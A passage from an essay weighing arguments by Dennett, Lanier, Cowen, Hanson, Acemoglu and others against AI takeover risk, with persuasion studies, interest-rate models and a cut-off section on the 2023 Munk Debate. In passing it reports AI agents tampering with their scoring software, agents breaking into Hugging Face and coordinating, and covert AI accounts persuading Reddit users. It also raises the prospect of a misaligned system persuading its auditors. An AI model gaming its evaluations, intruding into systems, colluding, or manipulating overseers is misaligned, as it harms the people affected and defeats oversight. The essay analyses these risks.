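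He developed this in March 2019 in a public conversation with Chalmers, which Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Unlike Searle, Dennett thought a computer could be conscious, since he regarded people as a kind of robot. But he compared building one to building a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but would be a foolish waste of money. He wanted smart tools, not artificial colleagues, because a colleague can take moral responsibility for a decision. He expected people to become dangerously dependent on ordinary software long before superintelligence arrived, just as drivers who rely on GPS forget how to read a map.

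Chalmers doubted that AI would remain a tool. He gave the example of navigation software, which first showed drivers a route, and then Tesla added a button that let the car follow it. He expected armies and stock traders to remove people from decisions as well, because a system that acts by itself is faster. Dennett replied that if market pressure made autonomous AI inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed". He saw two ways to build such a system. Engineers could install its goals from the top down, which he thought was much harder than people realize, or they could let it learn and evolve, in which case they would not control it.

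Dennett therefore accepted something close to step 2 (goals) and step 4 (failed correction) for machines that learn to act by themselves. He was calm in 2019 because he thought step 1 was very far off. He put Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, at less than 1% of the way to an intelligent, conscious AI, and said nobody knew how to turn it into an autonomous agent. Developers have since built agents by training neural networks, and such agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. They may not be conscious, but Dennett agreed in the same conversation that a very intelligent system need not be. He overestimated the difficulty, and the rest of his reasoning supports the people he disagreed with.

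### How counterfeit people would do their damage

Dennett was much more alarmed in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", which he published in The Atlantic in May 2023. Counterfeit people was his name for AI systems that pass as human beings, and Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". His argument goes like this:

- People instinctively treat anything that talks sensibly as a person. Dennett called this adopting the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. He thought even experts found it almost impossible to resist.
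- AI makes imitation cheap. For the first time, anybody can produce a fake person who passes for real online.
- As fakes spread, people stop trusting one another, even if they learn reliable ways to expose some of them.
- Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and people whom fakes have confused or frightened can't give it. They will accept policies that leave them open to more manipulation, or they will stop paying attention.

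Dennett had seen the instinct in the 1990s, when he helped with Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Cog was nowhere near conscious, but its eyes followed visitors around the room. One of his teaching assistants shook its hand while the arm was detached from the robot and clamped to a bench. The hand moved smoothly instead of jerking, and the assistant screamed that it was alive.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that Dennett's unease also came partly from DigiDan, a project by the philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel. They and a colleague trained a version of GPT-3 on Dennett's writings, then asked experts on his work to pick his real answer to a question from five options. The experts chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

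Trust can collapse even if few of the people you meet online are fake. Suppose answering a stranger's message is worth £1 to you if the stranger is real and costs you £20 if the stranger is fake, and you can't tell which. On average, you gain by answering only if fewer than 1 in 21 strangers are fake. Above that share, you do better to ignore everyone, even when about 95% of them are real.

Dennett died in April 2024. In interviews during his last year, he still said the loss of trust was a more pressing danger than lost jobs or changes in warfare.

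### His remedies and his critics

Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, with severe penalties. He also wanted AI companies to be strictly liable for misuse of their products, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence or bad intent. He proposed detecting counterfeit people with something like the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that many photocopiers detect and will not copy. Developers would put a watermark in everything their systems produced, and phones and computers would interrupt a marked message with a warning.

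The watermark is the weakest of these ideas. Anyone can download an AI model and run it without the marking software, and rewording a text can remove its watermark. A phone that warned people about marked fakes might also make the unmarked ones more believable.

Some readers of Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, thought Dennett had undermined his own case. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to predict it, so they asked how he could call a successful chatbot a fake. Other readers answered that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person, and that he treated pain and consciousness separately. This answer is convincing, and his proposal hardly needs a theory of mind anyway, because a program that poses as your daughter on the phone is a fraud whatever it believes.

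The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on a draft of the essay, raised more practical objections in *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023). He doubted the comparison with money. In his view, forgers mainly harmed the ruler, who controlled the currency in which people paid their taxes, and forged coins sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. States abolished the death penalty for forgery as power passed to parliaments. He also denied that democracy rests on informed consent, which he considered an impossible ideal in a large society. Parties, the press, interest groups and officials make up for what voters don't know.

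The history weakens Dennett's rhetoric more than his proposal, since states still punish forgers. The point about institutions is stronger, but political parties and newspapers also need to know whether the people writing to them are real.

The most serious objection was Schliesser's main worry, that fear of deception would lead governments to overreact and create a surveillance society. The surest way to prove that an account belongs to a human is to make everyone show identification, which would expose dissidents and others with good reasons to stay anonymous. Requiring only machines to identify themselves avoids this, but it relies on the honesty of whoever runs them.

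### Lanier's claim that there is no AI

In "There Is No A.I.", a New Yorker essay of April 2023, Lanier argued that what people call AI is a form of human collaboration, because a language model combines the work of the people whose writing went into it. He made the same case again on the podcast StarTalk in June 2026. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports that Lanier compared a model to Wikipedia, but with less visible contributors, far fewer of whom volunteered.

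Lanier called his description a practical choice in his interview with UnHerd, and he doesn't claim to have proved that machines lack minds. He argued that people who believe they face an alien intelligence don't know what to do about it and may lower their own standards to make it seem clever. When a judge in a Turing test can't distinguish a computer from a person, he pointed out, the computer may have improved or the judge may have become stupid.

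Lanier told the Guardian in 2023 that people might use technology in ways that made them stop understanding one another, until they no longer understood enough to act in their own interest and survive. He thought social media had already shown how this could begin, because very simple algorithms had made users a little more vain, paranoid and irritable, which was enough to change politics.

Lanier's remedy is "data dignity", which means tracing what a model produces back to the people whose work shaped it, and paying them. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes a calculation of how much each input influenced a result. The calculation might show, for example, that a chatbot behaved strangely towards a user because it was imitating a soap opera. Splitting $10 billion equally among a billion contributors would give each only $10. Lanier would instead pay the people who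 contributed most to a valuable answer, but this requires a reliable measure of influence, which is hard to compute for a model trained on trillions of words.

Tracing has a more basic limit as a safety measure, because reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that has no human author. Tracing might identify the people whose code taught OpenAI's agents to program, but it would not explain why the agents used that skill to tamper with their scoring software. Lanier's description can be accurate without refuting step 2, because a collaboration may pursue something that none of its members wants, as Chiang's corporations do.

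### Whether either man dismissed the risk

Dennett signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, in the same month as his Atlantic essay. The center checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so his is very probably real.

Dennett's signature implies that he thought the risk of extinction from AI deserved priority, but not that he expected a superintelligence to cause it. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, then explained that he did not believe AI would cause human extinction and had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Dennett may have been thinking of counterfeit people. Still, anyone who cites his 2015 answer to show that he dismissed existential risk should mention what he signed eight years later.

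Lanier's own statements are better evidence of his views than a signature would be. He declined to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it treated the technology as an alien entity. But in the UnHerd interview he described himself as "not anti-doomist" and said people could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". The *Current Top Links* page of his website lists a 2022 Guardian interview whose headline includes the words "Extinction is on the table". He rejects step 2, the idea of a machine with its own purposes, but accepts the stakes in step 5. It is fair to say that both men dismissed the takeover story, but not that Lanier or the later Dennett dismissed existential risk.

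### Experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers can test part of Dennett's forecast by measuring how far a conversation with AI changes people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes.

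The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved it another 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

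AI's advantage doesn't seem to come from posing as a person. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, participants rated it more humanlike, but it persuaded them less and only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant talked to an AI but some believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, which is nearly the opposite of what Dennett feared. Many people think an AI's opinions are fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it.

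The evidence supports him more on informed consent. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could strengthen their belief in it as well as weaken it. Instructing the AI to say only accurate things greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

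Researchers at the University of Zurich have already tested counterfeit people in practice, by secretly running AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Some accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual abuse. The researchers told the moderators in 2025 and dropped their plan to publish after an outcry. They reported in their draft that the accounts changed minds several times as often as human users did, and that nobody on the forum had voiced suspicion that they were AI. Unlike most people, however, the forum's members had come looking for arguments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examined the accounts' persuasive tactics.

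The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden influence over eight weeks rather than in a single sitting. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a question with two answers, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers concluded that survey experiments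 probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the November 2026 American midterms and found almost none. Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did better than the polls predicted in key races. This is weak evidence, since many things affect an election. Stronger evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them.

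That figure and the results of the eight-week experiment allow a rough comparison. If a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1.7% reply and each conversation has the full 21-point effect, it changes about 357 minds. A company that hid the same argument in a chatbot with 100,000 regular users would change about 1,000, at 1 point each. So even an effect that small could matter if one company controls a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But the 1-point estimate comes from one policy and one experiment, and users might discover the hidden argument.

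### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 giving systems already on the market more time. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

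California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and operators can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. Since January 2026, another state law has required disclosure that companion chatbots are AI if a reasonable person might mistake them for humans.

Neither California nor the EU has adopted the ban Dennett wanted. Both allow humanlike chatbots that identify themselves. Disclosure helps people decide whom to trust, but Tomaino's results suggest that it won't make them harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label made little difference. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them worked better, reducing its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested. Lawmakers could require companies to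 disclose that intention too, though a company that wants to hide it is unlikely to disclose it.

### Manipulation as a form of failed correction

Dennett presented manipulation as a nearer danger than a takeover. It is also a separate danger when people use AI to deceive one another. If a political party uses AI to fill a forum with fake voters, the AI is doing what the party intends, so solving alignment would not prevent the deception. Governments can act against it without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

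But manipulation could also lead to step 4, failed correction. In his essay, Dennett treated losing control of counterfeit people as a real possibility because, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce, and he feared that they would talk humanity into accepting its own subjugation. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the more specific possibility that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it.

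The obstacles to mass persuasion offer less protection in that case. A voter can ignore a text message, but an auditor has to read what the system writes. The system would need to convince only a few people, and only until they approved its release, so it wouldn't matter if the effect faded within months.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, auditors can run tests instead of taking the system's word, and they have reason to expect deception. Knowing the subject seems to help people resist persuasion only a little. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. None of these experiments tested trained auditors, so they don't show how often such an attempt would succeed.

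A general loss of trust could also keep people from correcting a dangerous AI, even if no misaligned system tried to persuade anyone. To stop such an AI, officials have to believe the evidence against it is genuine, and the public has to believe the officials. If people have learned to assume that any recording or whistleblower may be fake, they may ignore a true warning.

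## Economists who doubt the risk

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He also argues that people who fear extinction have no tested model and have not invested in line with their fear. His colleague Robin Hanson expects change to be gradual and power to stay spread across many competing systems. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has argued that people should worry about the harm AI already does rather than about superintelligence.

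Economists mostly lean the same way. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050, while the median economist expected it after 2070. In another survey, 64% of European economists expected AI to raise global growth to between 4% and 6% a year over the next decade, and the rest expected no change. These questions were about dates and growth, so the answers bear on capability (step 1), not extinction. Both surveys predate today's AI agents.

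### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen explained his position in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, a March 2023 blog post that The Free Press republished. He thought AI was about to end an unusual period without radical technological change, in which most living Americans had spent their lives. Nobody knew at the start where printing or fossil fuels would lead, and he thought the same was true of AI. He therefore argued for "radical agnosticism" and considered every specific scenario, including extinction, pretty unlikely.

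He also distrusted the way people come to believe in the risk. People can picture the world blowing up more easily than they can picture how a complicated society will adapt, so he expected anyone who reasons about the distant future for long enough to become a pessimist. That is a good reason to be wary of vivid stories like "AI 2027".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replied that Cowen had inferred "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He named this the safe uncertainty fallacy, then looked for a better argument that Cowen might have meant.

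One possible argument for a low risk was that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander answered that a critic could instead count how often more intelligent human species have replaced less intelligent ones, which would put the rate near 100%. Another possible argument was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander responded by imagining that astronomers had spotted an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, but listing more harmless possibilities wouldn't make an attack less likely.

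Alexander's own rule has the same flaw. He wrote that if you know nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. But if you know nothing about bloxors, you would also have to give a probability of 50% to each of their being entirely red, entirely blue and entirely green, which adds up to 150%. Neither man can get a probability from ignorance alone, so Alexander has to base his estimate of 33% on the alignment argument, and Cowen needs a separate argument for his "distant possibility".

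Cowen argued separately that the stable period was ending anyway, so refusing AI would bring upheaval without its benefits. He wrote that AI could help with other existential risks, and that China might lead if America waited. He saw no realistic prospect of an international agreement. He still supported alignment research and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

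This argument can justify accepting some risk, but its strength depends on the probability of extinction, which he declined to give. If AI added a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, its help against pandemics could easily outweigh that. If it added a one in three chance, it would have to prevent an enormous amount of other danger to be worth the risk.

Cowen still thinks little can stop or significantly slow AI's advance. When a friend asked him in the summer of 2026 what could, he answered, "Not much." If he is right, campaigning for a pause is a waste of effort. But his answer supports step 4, failed correction, because a technology that nobody can slow down is more dangerous if something goes wrong. Governments have stopped harmful technologies before. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though industry could replace those chemicals cheaply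 and no army depended on them.

His forecast for the economy is calmer. In a keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he predicted that human bottlenecks would limit AI's effect on annual growth to a rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. Those bottlenecks slow down anyone who needs customers, permits or cooperative colleagues. They offer less protection against a system that breaks into a computer network, because breaking in doesn't require anyone's permission.

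### Reading the risk from interest rates

Economists often treat market prices as a summary of what informed people believe. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a way to apply this to AI, and Cowen's blog publicized it the same month in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* They looked at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A simplified version of their formula is

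*r* ≈ ρ + δ + θ*g*

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- ρ is time preference, the extra return people want simply because they prefer to have things sooner.
- δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Savings are useless to someone who won't be there to spend them, so a higher δ makes people less willing to lend.
- *g* is the growth rate of consumption. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now.
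- θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to a person who is getting richer.

With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, *g* at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. A bond that pays $1 in 30 years is worth 1/1.03³⁰, or 41 cents. A 2% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate to 5% and lowers the price to 23 cents. The table gives the results for smaller risks.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Yearly chance (δ) | Real interest rate | Price of the bond |
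|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 41 cents |
| 5% | 0.17% | 3.2% | 39 cents |
| 10% | 0.35% | 3.4% | 37 cents |
| 33% | 1.3% | 4.3% | 28 cents |
| 45% | 2% | 5.0% | 23 cents |

In each row, the price is roughly 41 cents multiplied by the chance that somebody is alive to collect the dollar.

Rapid growth has a much larger effect. If AI raised growth to 30% a year and investors were certain of it, the formula would give a real interest rate of 31%. But the American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of minus 2.4% in autumn 2021.

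To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues then used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) a 2% to 4% chance of arriving in any given year. They assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise economic growth to 30%. Their model put the 30-year interest rate at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI were impossible. If transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the rate would have been 13 percentage points higher than without it. They concluded that either transformative AI was further away than these forecasts implied or investors had made a mistake that somebody could profit from.

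There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, savings and spending on education rose after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that, during the Cold War, Americans saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely. These findings make the mechanism believable, though they don't show that bond markets can price an unprecedented extinction.

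A low rate is evidence against powerful AI arriving soon (step 1), but it is almost no evidence about whether that AI would pose an existential risk (steps 2 to 5). Investors would stop saving whether they expected paradise or extinction. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that the AI would be misaligned from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The test also could not detect a risk the size of Carlsmith's original 5%. Even if all of that risk fell within 30 years, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the rate. The American 30-year real rate rose by about two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

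### Why a believer might not bet

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen argued that people who expect catastrophe should buy puts, which are contracts that pay out when prices fall. Some people had answered that markets are bad at pricing distant, unusual risks. Cowen replied that this was "all the more reason" to buy, since the puts would then be cheap. He also dismissed people who pointed to the shares they owned, because a person can be completely wrong about the future and still earn a normal return on shares.

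Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A put option pays off only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the money. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this exception for a takeover so sudden that markets never react, but thought anyone relying on it had to believe both in such a takeover and in very inattentive investors.

They also suggested borrowing, a bet that doesn't depend on other investors. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and the interest rate is zero. If you borrow $10 today, you expect to repay only $5. You would want to keep borrowing unless the rate reached 100%. In practice, few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate, and if the risk is 1% or 2% a year, a bank's margin could cancel the advantage.

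Timing is another obstacle. Suppose an investor spends 2% of her savings every year on puts that last a year. If the market stays calm for 15 years, she has lost 26% of her savings, even if she is right in the sixteenth. Shorting bonds, a bet that their prices will fall, has the same problem. A fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds loses about 60% of its value if rates rise by three points, so betting against it could be very profitable. But if rates first fall by one point, the bet loses about 20%, and a professional manager may have no clients left by the time rates rise.

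Matthew Yglesias, a political writer, gave a simpler answer to the challenge in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). People worried about AI had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. This advice follows from their beliefs, because they expect AI to become enormously powerful and think it might then kill everyone, and an investor can profit only from the first outcome. For example, someone who sees a 60% chance of a boom, a 30% chance of little change and a 10% chance of extinction would not earn anything from a put option in any of the three cases.

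Cowen is right that owning Nvidia shows only a belief in step 1. Yglesias found it a little embarrassing that the worriers' portfolios look so much like the optimists'. But that similarity makes portfolios a poor way to judge who is sincere, because the fear of extinction gives an investor so little to trade on. Some people have made the bet anyway, including Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who wrote publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds.

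Even if every worried person placed a bet, prices might hardly move, because they reflect something like an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If investors with 5% of the money put the yearly chance of extinction at 2% and the rest put it at zero, the average would be 0.1%, and the bond in the table would still be worth about 40 cents.

### What happened to yields when new models came out

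In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in interest rates instead of their level. They measured US government bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. The simple formula predicts that yields should rise if investors see a release as a sign of faster growth or greater danger. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

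When the first version appeared in 2025, Cowen's blog answered the question in its title with a single word, "No". 

That post, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), then quoted the abstract, in which Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falling yields as a sign of lower expected growth, a smaller perceived chance of an extreme outcome, or both. By July 2026 they had added more releases to their analysis and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI.

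Their result is hard to interpret. In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. If the second effect had lasted and accumulated, 30 releases would have cut that estimate by about 3 points. It seems unlikely that investors started with an estimate that high, or that each more powerful model reassured them.

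Other explanations don't require either belief. AI may enrich people who save a lot, and they may put some of the money into government bonds. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields are bad news for AI. Growth from AI might make government debt safer, for example. In the model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If rates can fall when investors expect an AI boom, low rates are weaker evidence that they don't expect one.

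### The demand for a model

In May 2023 Cowen argued on the podcast EconTalk that the worriers needed a more convincing case, according to the summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*. He wanted them to publish in peer-reviewed journals and to produce a mathematical model of how the world would end, which people could check against data as they do with climate models. He also thought the worriers were too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that was far from certain.

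Carlsmith's calculation and the theorem by Turner and his colleagues supply parts of such a model, but neither gives the testable predictions Cowen wanted. A climate model starts from physical laws and a long temperature record, but nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent systems.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asked how much it would be worth paying to lower the chance that AI kills people, leaving aside how it might do so. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules, so by that measure avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also compared the risk with that of Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of that disease, which killed about 0.3% of them.

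In his model, society spends money during a dangerous period, usually ten years, at the end of which extinction either happens or doesn't. If the risk without any spending is *R*, then spending an amount *x* lowers it to

(1 − φ)*R* + φ*R*e^(−α*x*)

Here φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α measures how effectively spending removes it. The first term is the risk that remains no matter how much society spends. The second shrinks as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. Society should keep spending until another dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption.

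Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which spending can remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

He gives a rough rule for when to spend nothing. In the baseline, removing the half of the risk that can be removed is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying that by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the number of years (10) gives 3. Any result above 1 justifies some spending. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

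Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These figures count only people alive today. Giving modest weight to future generations raised the average to 18.4%.

Jones assumes, rather than derives, that the risk lies between 0% and 2%, with every value equally likely. He considers this conservative because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% or 10%. He therefore answers people who say that even a 1% risk is too speculative to justify much spending, but not those who question where the 1% comes from. A skeptic who puts the risk at one in a million can accept every equation and still conclude that society should spend nothing.

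He also makes an assumption about how effective the spending would be. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and the alignment field may not have enough good ideas or trained researchers to use it. The model allows for ineffective spending, which is one reason so many runs end at zero, but it can't show whether actual spending would be effective.

Other economists have reached similar conclusions, with similar gaps. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society invests far too little in AI safety, but their results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. An earlier paper by Jones gives Cowen some support, finding that accepting a fairly large risk of extinction could be worthwhile if AI also made people live longer.

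### Acemoglu on the harm AI does now

Acemoglu made his case in a 2021 Washington Post column, which Alexander quotes at length in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* Acemoglu wrote that people should be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He argued that existing systems were replacing workers, helping governments and companies watch people, and distorting democratic debate. He ended by asking readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence.

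Alexander objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. Climate change contributes to wildfires today, but that doesn't mean it can't cause famine in 2100. He also checked the evidence on jobs. Acemoglu had cited his own paper, which found that firms that adopted AI hired fewer people for other work, but also found no detectable effect on employment across whole occupations or industries. That criticism was fair in 2021, though data from before ChatGPT can't show how AI is affecting jobs now.

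Acemoglu did offer one reason to doubt step 1 when he said that AI was nowhere near true reasoning. He has remained doubtful about AI's economic effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He based that figure on early studies of which tasks AI could do, and AI systems can now do far more.

Some of Alexander's readers defended Acemoglu by arguing that public attention is limited, so concern about extinction takes attention away from workers and surveillance victims who need it. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander agreed that this could make sense but asked why people apply the reasoning to some pairs of problems and not others. Survey experiments have since found little sign of such a trade-off among the public.

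The two kinds of danger are also harder to separate than the column suggests. Rulers have usually needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives ordinary people some power over them. If AI replaced people in all three roles and also watched for dissent, a small group might keep control indefinitely. Humanity would then permanently lose its prospects, which makes this an existential risk even if the AI did exactly what the group intended. Alignment research alone would not prevent this, but Acemoglu's concern for workers and democratic oversight might.

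Daron Acemoglu's academic work is more cautious than his column. In 2024, he and Todd Lensman published a model of a technology that could bring both large benefits and a disaster. They found that if the damage is irreversible, society may do best to delay adopting the technology while learning more. Many AI safety proponents recommend something similar.

### Hanson on gradual change and competition

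Hanson has disputed the takeover story longer than the other economists have. In 2008 he debated Yudkowsky about it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress has nearly always come from many small innovations, which spread before any one firm or country can pull far ahead. He expected AI to develop the same way, with many systems competing under laws that keep each in check.

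In 2023 he added that the takeover story requires several unlikely things to happen together. A system has to improve much faster than its rivals, acquire goals that conflict with its owners' interests, and do both without the owners noticing in time. He suggested making AI companies liable for incidents that come close to this, to give them a reason to watch for it.

If Hanson is right about speed, people have more time to notice and fix mistakes, which weakens step 4. His view is also a sound reply to the most sudden versions of the intelligence explosion. One participant in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, answered that there are probably simple designs for a system that could plan its way to almost any outcome, so computer science may be a better guide than past trends. But even if such designs exist, that doesn't show anyone will find one suddenly. METR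 found that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, but a doubling in pace is still far from one project overtaking the world.

Gradual change can still end badly. Suppose AI systems come to control 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. They would control half of the world's wealth after about 19 years, without any sudden jump. People would be richer than before, and Hanson thinks they could live comfortably on their investments, much as retired people do.

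Hanson's argument depends on AI systems continuing to respect human property. He expects them to because they would need property law to deal with one another, and robbing one group would put the whole system in doubt. Retired people, though, have other protections, since they can vote and have children who care about them. European settlers in the Americas enforced property rights among themselves for centuries while taking land from the people who already lived there.

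Competition protects people only if the competitors don't cooperate. A few companies build the most capable models, and each can run thousands of copies of the same one. The agents in the Hugging Face incident started out separately, but many ended up working together.

Hanson also disagrees about what would count as a catastrophe. He regards advanced AI systems as a kind of descendant, and points out that human descendants would also come to have values we dislike. On this view, it need not be a disaster if machines gradually replace people. Someone can accept his forecast but reject that judgment, and a person who wants humans to survive would find the slow change he predicts reassuring only if laws continued to protect humans.

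## The 2023 Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About 3,000 people attended, according to 3M Health Information Systems' *AI talk*. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asks its audience to vote before and after each event, a kind of contest Pinker later refused to join.

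Pinker and Chiang reached large audiences because of fame they had earned in other fields. The Munk organizers relied on their speakers' scientific standing instead. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) billed the speakers as "four AI experts and pioneers", and all four do research on AI. Tegmark, also known as a cosmologist, is the closest to an outsider, but he was studying machine learning by then. Bengio and LeCun, who were on opposite sides, had shared the Turing Award, so the audience could not use the prize to decide who was right.

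### The opening arguments

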